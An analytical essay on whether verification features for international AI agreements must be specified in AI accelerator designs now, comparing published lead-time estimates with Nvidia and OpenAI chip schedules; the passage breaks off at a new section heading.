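# Chip lead times and the case for specifying on-chip verification features now

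## The claim and the chip terms it depends on

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs, which developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) use by the tens of thousands. Many proposals for international agreements on AI therefore focus on these chips. A treaty might cap the computation that goes into a single model, or require safety tests before a large training run continues. Each side would want evidence that the other was complying, and getting that evidence is called verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that chips are a convenient place to look for evidence because frontier AI needs them, large clusters are hard to hide, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced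 ones.

Some researchers want to put part of the checking inside the chip. An on-chip verification feature is a function built into an accelerator that lets another party check a claim about where the chip is or what it has computed. Chips take years to design, make and install, so work on such features might have to begin well before any government has agreed to use them. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was an early statement of this view. CNAS thought development would most likely take years and the need could become acute within several years, and it urged policymakers to begin at once.

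### The argument in steps

1. Some agreements that governments may want can work only if accelerators have verification features built in.
2. Such a feature has to enter a chip's design before the design freeze, the point after which the design team accepts no new functions.
3. Years pass between the freeze and the time when chips with the feature do most frontier training.
4. Governments may want the agreements within those years.
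5. So somebody has to specify the features now.

Premises 2 and 3 are matters of engineering. Nobody can add circuits to a chip after it has been manufactured, and replacing chips is expensive. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 accelerators, about the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. On premise 3, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes scattering thousands of small cut-off circuits across a chip, lists delay among its unsolved problems because hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and new accelerators need longer still to displace old ones. The lead time is the time from the start of serious work on a feature until enough chips have the feature for it to serve its purpose. Published estimates range from about two years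 to about eight.

Premise 1 is partly an engineering claim and partly a judgement about what governments will tolerate. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and features inside the chip are only one of them. The others are network taps that intercept data passing between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include on-chip verification, and all four also include off-chip methods.

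Premise 1 therefore looks too strong as a general statement about AI agreements. It is more plausible when one state wants to know what another's chips computed and the other will not show inspectors its code or models, because features inside the chip have direct access to the computation, while outside devices can only support inferences about it. Even then, governments have some choice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

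Premise 4 is a judgement about need, so chipmakers' schedules can't settle it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies had planned enormous data-centre construction for 2025 to 2030, and developers might still be using that hardware after 2030. As of December 2026, their target year is weeks away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds a second deadline: governments can require a feature in all advanced chips only while a handful of firms make them, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those firms. Assessments differ on how long this concentration will last. Ansari cites one that puts Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away, and another that has Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

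Step 5 does not quite follow from the four premises. The need must also be likely enough to justify the cost, and the people who write the specification must know roughly what to ask for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second condition. It proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which a separate auditable processor sits with the accelerator in a protected enclosure and checks what the accelerator does. The parties can load new rules into that processor later, so only the hardware has to be settled early.

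They are less sure about the first worry. They expect some readers to find the scheme excessive for the problems AI poses today, and others to think the danger is so close that the hardware will come too late. They grant that one of these groups may be right. The case for starting now holds only if the hardware is needed late enough for the chips to be ready, but early enough that a delay in starting would matter.

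### From architecture to data centre

Architects first decide how many arithmetic units an accelerator will have, how much memory will sit beside them and how the chip will exchange data with its neighbours. Engineers turn those decisions into circuits and test them in simulation. At the design freeze they stop accepting new functions, because each late addition would force them to repeat finished tests, so a verification feature proposed after this point has to wait for the next chip. When the layout is complete, the team sends the design to the factory, a step known as tape-out. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon, and sends back the first samples. A serious fault in the samples can mean a respin, which is a corrected version with new masks and another pass through the factory. If the samples work, output rises to volume production, a stage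 called the ramp, and data-centre operators install servers containing the chips. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) put the usual time from the start of design to installation at 18 to 24 months for accelerators of that period, with a service life of at least three years needed to make a chip worth producing. Because of that long service life, the new chip joins a large stock of older ones, and a developer can go on training with hardware that lacks the feature. Displacement is the replacement of that stock by new chips, and displacement time runs from the sale of the new generation until older chips no longer matter for frontier training.

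### Firmware, keys and attestation

Most proposals for on-chip features reuse parts that phones, servers and some accelerators already contain. *Firmware* is low-level code that runs on the chip and that the maker can update after sale. For example, a correction to how a GPU handles its memory can reach chips that have been in a data centre for years. A *security block* is a part of a chip, separate from the main computing circuits, that holds secret keys and checks code. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security block that a chipmaker could build into a larger chip.

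*Secure boot* is a check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by its maker. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes the product brief for Nvidia's H100, according to which a dedicated component authenticates the firmware before the GPU can start. The same component provides rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older signed version that lacks a newer restriction.

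A *device key* is a secret number, unique to one chip, that the chip uses to sign messages. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture. In *remote attestation*, a chip uses its key to sign a statement about its identity and the code it runs, and another party checks the statement from a distance. A regulator could use this to confirm that ten thousand chips abroad had all installed a required update.

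The same signature can support a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs and returns. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. All this fails if somebody copies the key out of the chip, because a computer anywhere could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks.

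*Confidential computing* means running a workload in a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety evaluations confidentially, in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

An *operating licence* is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid one, a chip stops working or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares it to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. The sample licence in Petrie's design lets one specific chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

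Hardware is *tamper-evident* if physical interference leaves traces that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal on a server case. Petrie and Aarne distinguish this from tamper response, in which the device reacts to interference by permanently disabling the accelerator before an attacker can extract its keys. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what a chip has already done. A guarantee about future use needs tamper response, because a state that has decided to break an agreement openly has no reason to worry about leaving traces.

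### Three routes to a verification feature

There are different ways to add these parts to an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne compare the options on speed, security and how sophisticated the checks can be.

| Route | What changes | Chips it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware on existing chips | The maker signs and distributes an update | Installed chips that already have secure boot and related protections | Can be no more secure than the hardware underneath |
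| A device attached to existing chips | A separate processor, network card or sensor goes in beside the accelerator, ideally within a sealed enclosure | Installed chips, with less help from their maker | Easier to detach or deceive |
| New silicon | The maker adds circuits to the chip or its board | Future chips only | Years of preparation, for each type of accelerator |

They also discuss software on the ordinary processors that manage accelerators. It is the easiest option for outsiders to build, but it changes nothing on the accelerator and relies on security features the machine already has.

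Attached devices vary in what they can observe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a power meter or a bandwidth monitor cannot attest to internal details of the computation. A modified network card can observe much more, since data passing between servers goes through it. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers might be able to build one without help from the accelerator's designer.

Premise 2 applies in full only to new silicon. If firmware or an attached device can do the job, an agreement need not wait for the next chip design, and specifying silicon now is much less urgent. But what designers include in a chip before the design freeze limits what firmware can add later. Petrie could propose licensing for the H100 because Nvidia had already given the chip secure boot and rollback protection, which Ansari points out were meant to protect customers who share cloud machines. This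 is a reason to specify a strong general-purpose security block early, even before anyone knows what rules it might serve. The routes can also be used in sequence. Petrie intended the same signed licences to work first with updated firmware and later with better-protected hardware, so that regulators could keep one approval process.

### Two purposes, two levels of trust

How good a feature has to be depends on who is checking whom. The United States might use the location check to find out whether accelerators sold to a buyer in one country have ended up in another, which is the concern behind the Chip Security Act. In that case, the government can trust the chipmaker and give it orders, its opponents are smugglers and their customers, and even partial success is useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that would disable a chip if it detected tampering or an unauthorised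 border crossing. The stated aim is to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, with no claim to perfect security.

Smuggling poses one difficulty that a treaty might avoid. CNAS considers tamper evidence adequate where inspectors can periodically examine the hardware, but they won't be able to examine a smuggled chip. The chip must either stop working by itself or trigger an alert when it fails to respond.

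If the United States and China each promised to keep training below some limit, Nvidia's signature on the firmware would reassure only the Americans. Chinese officials would have to believe that American-designed chips report accurately on American training runs, and that the same feature in China is not a means of spying or remote shutdown. American officials would have to believe that China, which has its own laboratories and would possess the chips, had not altered them. Ansari thinks that attacks on individual chips, such as editing their circuits with an ion beam, are too laborious to repeat thousands of times, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture that affects a whole production run. For treaties, Ansari recommends tamper evidence backed by inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear facilities. Petrie and colleagues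 would also publish the designs for experts from both sides to review, and take apart sampled components to check that they match the designs.

It is unsettled whether any of this can satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Petrie and colleagues hope that export rules and commercial demand for security will put early versions into data centres, where use would expose their flaws, and that governments could then adapt them for the harder task of verifying an agreement. These chips would have left the factory without international scrutiny, so Petrie and colleagues would accept them only as a temporary measure. A feature could meet every requirement of export tracking and be in every new accelerator by the end of the decade, but still not convince a rival government that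 an agreement is being kept.

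## Published estimates of the lead time

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make chip security good enough for governance. The estimate was for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and any required operating licence were up to date. Existing chips had some of the parts, and CNAS thought the missing functions could probably be added with moderate effort. The 18 months to four years is mainly for the harder task of protecting the module from an owner with tools and time.

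The estimate covers development only. Firms would still have to manufacture, sell and install the protected chips, and CNAS's summary of its report gives no period for this. Ansari credits the CNAS report with a further four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", which would make the total five and a half to eight years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog that counts from early 2026, cites the same report for an estimate of four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof chips, with deployment still to come. The two may be referring to different levels of protection, but at the slow end, Ansari's eight years include deployment and the post's do not. It is safest to credit CNAS only with the 18 months to four years and to attribute the longer figures to Ansari and the post.

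Scher and Thiergart cover a wider range of verification measures, but with less confidence. Their November 2024 report lists dozens, each with a rough time to "design and implement". They estimate one to three years for chips that can sign messages securely, one to four for confidential computing, and one to five each for tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips. For the main flexHEG design, in which a protected processor supervises the accelerator, they estimate two to five years.

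All these figures assume a political effort on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart also assume that a project needing thousands of people would have no trouble finding them. They call their assumptions very optimistic and their estimates preliminary and quick. Two to five years is therefore closer to what a crash programme might achieve than to a forecast.

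Scher and Thiergart's flexHEG figure is also only partly an estimate for new silicon, because inspectors could fit the device to chips already in use or add it to new ones on the way to a data centre. When a measure does need new chips, they say implementation tends to take long because those chips must first become a significant share of all computing power.

Petrie and Aarne estimate design time and displacement time separately and add them. Their total applies to a flexHEG built into the accelerator's main chip or its circuit board.

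- Adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years.
- After a new generation goes on sale, another 2.7 to 3.9 years pass before the older one stops being useful for frontier development, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI.
- The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

The published estimates measure lead time from when the accelerator's manufacturer begins active work. They exclude time spent persuading the manufacturer or passing a law to compel it.

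### The estimates from a common start date

The table below assumes that serious work begins in January 2027. For Ansari's estimate, it uses the sum of the two parts, 5.5 to 8 years, rather than Ansari's rounded total of "6 to 8+ years".

| Estimate | What has happened by the end | Years | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Leading firms have developed adequate hardware security | 1.5–4 | July 2028 to January 2031 |
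| Scher and Thiergart, secure signing on chips | Design and implementation are complete | 1–3 | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| Scher and Thiergart, main flexHEG design | Design and implementation are complete, on new or existing chips | 2–5 | January 2029 to January 2032 |
| Petrie and Aarne, design only | All leading accelerator designs include the feature | 1–4 | January 2028 to January 2031 |
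| Petrie and Aarne, with displacement | Older chips no longer matter for frontier development | 3.7–7.9 | September 2030 to November 2034 |
| Ansari | Deployment is sufficiently widespread | 5.5–8 | July 2032 to January 2035 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, fully tamper-proof | Major data centres have replaced their chips | 6–12 | January 2033 to January 2039 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-evident retrofits | Wide deployment, with inspections | 3–8 | January 2030 to January 2035 |

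January 2027 is an optimistic start date. The blog post allows about a year for governments to draft policies and tell chipmakers what they want before full effort begins. The same allowance would make every date in the table about a year later. The post also stresses that its ranges describe what is feasible, not what is likely.

### Why the ranges differ

The estimates differ less than the table suggests. Without displacement, Petrie and Aarne's range is one to four years, close to CNAS's 18 months to four years, and it overlaps heavily with Scher and Thiergart's figures. Most of the remaining spread comes from the estimates using different end points.

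Where a lead-time estimate should end depends on what the feature is for. If the United States wants to know whether exported accelerators have stayed in the country that bought them, a location check is useful from the first shipment, because the government can trace each chip that has it. Older chips without the check remain a problem, but the check still helps with new ones. The design figure therefore matters most for this purpose, and a start in January 2027 gives results between 2028 and early 2031.

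A cap on the size of training runs is different, because a government with half of its country's computing power in chips that cannot report what they have done can run the forbidden training on those chips. The parties would have to wait for new chips to displace the old ones, or cover the old ones in another way, such as with attached devices or inspectors. If inspectors counted and watched the old chips, an agreement might start well before the dates in the longer rows. Parties with no access to each other's data centres would need something close to Petrie and Aarne's full period.

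Estimates also depend on the assumed adversary, and sometimes differ by years for what looks like the same feature. One example is the location check described earlier, which times a chip's signed reply to a server. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a set of proposals for American export policy, expects chipmakers to be able to introduce it "with little delay", using functions that advanced chips already have. Scher and Thiergart also see no major technological hurdle, but allow two to four years. They assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, and they are unsure whether current chips would protect their keys against a physical attack. The export proposals are aimed at a weaker adversary, against whom the existing protection may be enough.

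CNAS similarly distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It would start with firmware updates for exported chips, then add tamper-evident hardware where inspectors can visit, and develop tamper-proof hardware over later chip generations. A single lead time for "on-chip verification" hides the differences between these stages. The blog post estimates months for the firmware stage and years for the tamper-proof stage, and both estimates could be right.

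The published sums may also leave something out. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for developing hardware security, while Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years for adding changes to accelerator designs. If chipmakers had to finish the security research before starting the design, and then wait for displacement, the three periods would total 5.2 to 11.9 years. Counted from January 2027, they would end between 2032 and late 2038.

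In practice, the work would probably overlap. CNAS suggests that academic and commercial laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures outside the chip companies, which would integrate them later. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building security blocks from standard circuit components, which would avoid another possible delay because factories could make them with existing processes. But if the enclosure needs changes to the chip's package or cooling, the design team would have to know before it finalized those parts, so less of the work could overlap and the total time would grow.

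### How many independent estimates there are

The five publications give overlapping ranges, but they share too many authors and sources for the agreement to be reassuring. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the CNAS (2024) report, which CNAS produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Aarne and one co-author also produced the 3.7 to 7.9 year estimate. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report beside many of their entries for on-chip features, and cite an earlier flexHEG report by Petrie, Aarne and others for the main flexHEG design. They also thank Petrie and Withers for discussion or feedback. Ansari takes both parts of the total from CNAS, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also starts from CNAS.

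Few people have thought hard about these devices, and they have probably spoken to each other. The numbers could still be right, but one person's mistake about how chip companies work could affect every row of the table.

That sense seems to rest on little public evidence. Petrie and Aarne call their estimate of one to four years rough. In a footnote they say that Nvidia does not publicise its engineering schedules, and that "some sources", which they don't name, put a major architectural change at three years from design to rollout. None of the estimates in the table comes from a chipmaker. Ansari takes the timetable from CNAS, and uses a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for the security features in Nvidia's H100 and the research still needed to protect them from an owner with physical access.

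The missing evidence matters because the design figure accounts for three of the 4.2 years between the fast and slow ends of Petrie and Aarne's total. If their unnamed sources are right that design takes three years, the total narrows to between 5.7 and 6.9 years, and a start in January 2027 leads to displacement between September 2032 and November 2033. If a chipmaker could add a modest security feature in one year, displacement might come as early as September 2030.

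The displacement figure is better supported because it comes from data on installed computing power, but it still depends on growth. New chips quickly outweigh old ones when total computing power is rising fast, and Petrie and Aarne warn that slower growth would lengthen the wait. They are unsure whether the exponential trend can continue past 2030, when AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. By their figures, if work starts in January 2027, chips with a built-in flexHEG could still be displacing older ones well after 2030.

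The 2026 publications add little new engineering evidence. Ansari reuses the older figures and says readers should treat them as reported estimates, not independently verified ones. The blog post subtracts about a year from the development time to account for progress since January 2024, but its author feels "quite uncertain" about doing so.

The post's account of that progress is mixed. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and researchers demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but by the time of the post its author could find no active flexHEG project. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were working on physical protection, while the CNAS estimate appears to assume that chip companies lead the work. On this evidence the case for subtracting a year is weak, because a start-up can develop an enclosure but only the accelerator's designer can add a new function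 to the accelerator.

The post suggests that highly capable AI systems might speed up technical development, or that frightened governments might give the work much higher priority. Its ranges assume fairly normal circumstances and exclude both possibilities.

### Ansari's closing window

Ansari mainly adds dates for the loss of leverage that would follow if chipmaking spread beyond a few firms. In the pessimistic scenario the leverage has eroded by about 2032, and in the optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. Ansari compares these dates with the time needed for development and deployment and concludes that there is "essentially no margin for delay".

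The strength of the conclusion depends on when one expects the window to close. A programme that began when Ansari's paper appeared, in April 2026, would finish between October 2031 and April 2034. One that begins in January 2027 would finish between July 2032 and January 2035. If the window closes in 2032, even the fastest version is now at or past the limit. If it closes in 2036, the slowest version finishes a year early and the fastest more than three years early. Ansari presents the dates as scenarios, so a government can't use them to determine which of these situations it is in.

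Ansari also applies the development estimate too broadly, giving the same 18 months to four years for four different projects: counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, the flexHEG, and operating licences enforced by hardware. CNAS was estimating only the work needed to secure a module on a chip. Proving how a model was trained is a different kind of problem, in which a developer would save records during training and a verifier would replay parts of the run to check them. Ansari notes that existing schemes lack a proof of security and that none can yet handle frontier training at a tolerable cost. There is no obvious reason why that research should take the same amount of time as hardening a chip.

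A government needs leverage when manufacturers decide what to put in their chips and when those chips go on sale. It may need it less during the four years in which the chips spread. On Ansari's figures, development would end between July 2028 and January 2031, before even the pessimistic closing date. Every chip sold from then on could carry the feature, and the chips already sold would still exist if the window closed in 2032.

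The government would lose control over any state that could then buy or make chips without the feature. This would be a serious loss for an agreement between the United States and China, because China is the state most likely to have its own supply. Buyers with no alternative would keep installing chips with the feature, so the deadline is less strict for them.

Two of the trends that Ansari expects to close the window have little to do with who makes the chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and better methods of distributed training let developers spread one training run over many sites. The efficiency trend weakens any rule based on computing power. But distributed training may strengthen the case for on-chip features, because a chip that reports its own work is still useful when the cluster is spread across a continent. Scher and Thiergart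 expect distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

Policy may also change the deadline. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which excessively strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation. A compulsory feature that foreign buyers regard as an American off-switch could have the same effect, so that chips without it arrive sooner. This is a reason to design the feature carefully, even if the engineering has to start early.

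Ansari's argument supports starting soon more than it supports any particular date. It applies most strongly to an agreement with China that depends on features in new silicon and cannot rely on inspectors. If a feature can be added to existing chips, much less of the timetable applies.

### The 2027 goal and the faster routes

Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, a nearer deadline that was difficult to meet by their own estimate for integrated hardware. Even if a manufacturer had begun when they published, in April 2025, older chips would not have stopped mattering for frontier development until sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

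This comparison is slightly unfair, because the goal was to get flexHEGs into new data centres, which did not require the old chips to become irrelevant. Design time is a better test. If design had started in April 2025 and taken one to four years, the first suitable chips would have gone on sale between April 2026 and April 2029. The shorter design times would have met the goal. The three years quoted by the unnamed sources would have meant spring 2028, too late for 2027 and for much of the construction that Petrie and Aarne wanted to equip with flexHEGs.

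They had other reasons to look beyond integrated hardware, which needs a lot of help from the manufacturer, whose designs are proprietary, and separate preparation for each type of accelerator. They wanted a system that would work with the different accelerators frontier developers use, and ideally one that governments could add at short notice even if they had not spent years cooperating before a treaty. A feature that must be added to every chip design before the design is frozen is poorly suited to those aims.

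New silicon may also fail to reach some of the countries a treaty would need to cover. Petrie and Aarne point out that a country barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips will keep using older ones. The 2.7 to 3.9 years of displacement might never begin there, even if Nvidia added the feature promptly. Hardware that inspectors could attach to the chips already in the country would avoid this problem.

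For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne focused on options that could be ready relatively soon, although they still consider integration into the chip the best option for security and access to data.

Published estimates suggest that attached hardware would save some time but would still take years. Scher and Thiergart think a team could design and test one version of the flexHEG in less than two years, before fitting it to existing chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives an estimate of two to four years to deploy retrofitted parts if integration goes smoothly, which it attributes to a flexHEG report. Work begun in January 2027 would then lead to deployment between 2029 and early 2031. Petrie and Aarne's total for integrated hardware is 1.7 years later at the fast end and 3.9 years later at the slow end.

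Manufacturing and installation could take up part of the time saved. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world, and that mass-producing sensors to monitor them could take from many months to a couple of years. A protected processor with its own enclosure is more complicated than a sensor, and every new accelerator sold without one adds to the number inspectors would have to retrofit.

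The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it finds that verifying rules on AI development and deployment in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One of its schemes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres. The estimate of "a few years" is vague, but it does not include waiting for a new generation of accelerators to replace the old one.

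*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, consider staged compliance dates. Location checks could be required early because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. Some other mechanisms may need years of research before anyone can implement them securely. A single date for all mechanisms would either delay location checks or require features that no chipmaker could yet supply.

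## How long chipmakers take from design to volume production

Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for design. Outsiders can partly check this estimate because chipmakers tell investors when designs reach the factory, when customers get samples and when sales begin. These dates suggest that one year is too short for a new function in an accelerator's main circuits, and that two to three years is more realistic for a single company.

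Press figures for the design work are consistent with this. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the development of an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, and often longer. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out on a leading-edge node (one of the newest and densest manufacturing processes). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the same range for major architectural changes. These are rules of thumb, and they don't all use the same endpoint.

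### The stages and the last chance to add a function

Companies don't publish times for individual stages, so this table gives rough durations for a large accelerator on a leading-edge node. The stages before tape-out overlap and together take about 18 to 36 months. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chiplet is a small die that shares a package with others.

| Stage | Work | Rough duration | Room for a new security function |
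|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the main blocks and the paths between them | 3–9 months | Open |
| Logic design | Writing the circuits as code | 6–12 months | Open until the design freeze |
| Testing before manufacture | Simulating the circuits to find errors | 9–18 months, alongside design and layout | Corrections only, once the freeze has passed |
| Physical layout | Placing the transistors and wires | 6–12 months | Closed, unless engineers take something else out |
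| Tape-out and masks | Checking the final files and making the masks | About 1 month | Closed |
| Wafer processing | Building up the circuits layer by layer | 3–5 months | Closed |
| Packaging | Joining the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the compute die | 1–2 months | A chiplet, if the package has a place for it |
| Testing of first silicon | Running real programs on the samples | 2–6 months | Fuse settings and firmware |
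| Respin, if needed | Repeating the steps from masks onwards | 3–9 months | Small changes |
| Server qualification | Testing complete servers and racks | 3–6 months, partly alongside chip tests | Parts on the circuit board |
| Ramp | Raising output | 3–12 months | None before the next version |

For a verification feature, the early decisions are mostly about wiring. A counter of arithmetic operations needs connections to the arithmetic units, and an operating licence needs a way to stop them. Architects can easily add both while they are still deciding how data moves through the chip, but once layout has begun, engineers would have to move other circuits to make room. A self-contained security block can be added somewhat later, during logic design, if the architects have reserved space and connections for it.

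The freeze probably comes when final layout begins, six to twelve months before tape-out. Companies do not announce their freezes, so this range is an assumption, and the calendar estimates below depend on it.

After tape-out, a late addition requires at least a new set of masks, usually estimated at tens of millions of dollars on the newest processes, and several more months in the factory. The sales lost during that delay would cost far more. Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A feature that delayed such a launch by three months could postpone that much revenue, though the actual loss would be smaller because Nvidia could keep selling the previous generation. Chipmakers therefore still have a strong reason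 to refuse a late security function, even one whose circuits would cost almost nothing to manufacture.

### Blackwell: a small correction

Nvidia presented its Blackwell generation in March 2024 and shipped samples to customers in the fiscal quarter ending in late July. According to Data Center Dynamics, the press reported "unexpected design flaws" and a delay of about three months in early August. At the end of that month, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, the share of working chips from each wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024) described the fix as a respin of some layers of the B200 processor.

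Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the change was complete and had required no functional changes, in remarks reproduced by Wccftech. Nvidia's finance chief scheduled the production ramp for the fourth fiscal quarter (late October 2024 to late January 2025), in a commentary quoted by The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. Fortune (2024) noted that Nvidia had promised shipments in the second half of 2024, so the new date was at the late end of the original plan.

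Blackwell's tape-out date is not public, so we can't tell from its schedule how long the design took. If the press reports were right, correcting a few of the chip's layers took about three months, even though the change added no function and Nvidia had a strong incentive to hurry.

### Vera Rubin: a year from factory to customer

Vera Rubin, which combines a new GPU with a new processor and networking chips, has a fuller public record. In August 2025, NVIDIA's finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that all the platform's chips were "in fab", or in production at the factory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* took this to mean that tape-out was complete. The same month, TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that trial production would begin in October and the final design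 would be complete by March 2026. So engineers may keep correcting a chip after its first tape-out, but adding a new function at that stage would put the whole schedule at risk.

Nvidia sent its first Vera Rubin samples to customers in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* explained that partners then had to qualify and validate the platform before deploying it. Component production began to rise in the spring, and the first racks sold to customers shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. That was about twelve months after Nvidia announced that the chips were in the factory.

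Announcements of "production" are a poor guide to when a feature will reach users. Telepolis' *NVIDIA Rubin już tego lata. Jednak nie dla wszystkich* reported in early 2026 that Nvidia had declared Rubin to be in full production, but an executive at the server maker Quanta expected the first systems to reach customers in August. At the end of May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production", and the first systems reached customers in August, as the Quanta executive had expected.

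Nvidia called the Rubin ramp the fastest in its history, and its largest cloud customers put the systems to work in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. The number of chips in the first quarter was less striking. Before the quarter ended, Tom's Hardware estimated that $20 billion would buy between 183,500 and 286,100 Rubin GPUs if Nvidia sold them all in complete racks.

### Jalapeño: how long nine months can be

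OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and its partner Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, a custom chip for inference (running already-trained models), from initial design to tape-out in nine months. That appears to be shorter than all the usual figures, and OpenAI called it perhaps the fastest such project ever for an advanced high-performance chip.

The whole project took longer than nine months. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis based partly on a visit to the company's laboratory, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that the companies had already worked together for more than 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025, so they must have started no later than April 2024. The nine months seem to cover only the period after the team knew roughly what it wanted to build.

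Working silicon was in the laboratory by about late May 2026, six months after tape-out. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that production qualification was still under way and that the company planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. On 1 December, Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed an unconfirmed report of talks about where to install some 300 megawatts of the chips. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output near the end of that year. On that schedule, getting from first hiring to volume production would take almost three and a half years.

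| Milestone | Blackwell | Vera Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | Not public | Not public | Mid-2024 or earlier |
| Tape-out | Not public | Chips by August 2025, package in October 2025 | Package in November 2025 |
| Public presentation | March 2024 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| First samples | To customers, May–July 2024 | To customers, February 2026 | In OpenAI's laboratory, about May 2026 |
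| First deployment or sale | Planned for late 2024 or January 2025 | August 2026 | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Volume | Planned to rise through 2025 | August–October 2026 | Mostly late 2027 |

These dates make one year, the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range, seem implausible for a new function in the compute die. For Rubin and Jalapeño, about a year separates the finished design from the first deployment. Even at OpenAI's record pace, the whole process takes 22 months, with nine for design and thirteen for manufacturing and testing. Other companies have been much slower with custom chips. Shan and colleagues observe that Meta's and Microsoft's have made little progress despite a much longer effort.

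If two years is the practical minimum, Petrie and Aarne's shortest total, which includes the time to displace older chips, rises from 3.7 to 4.7 years. Work that began in January 2027 would then take until at least about September 2031.

### When factories and memory are full

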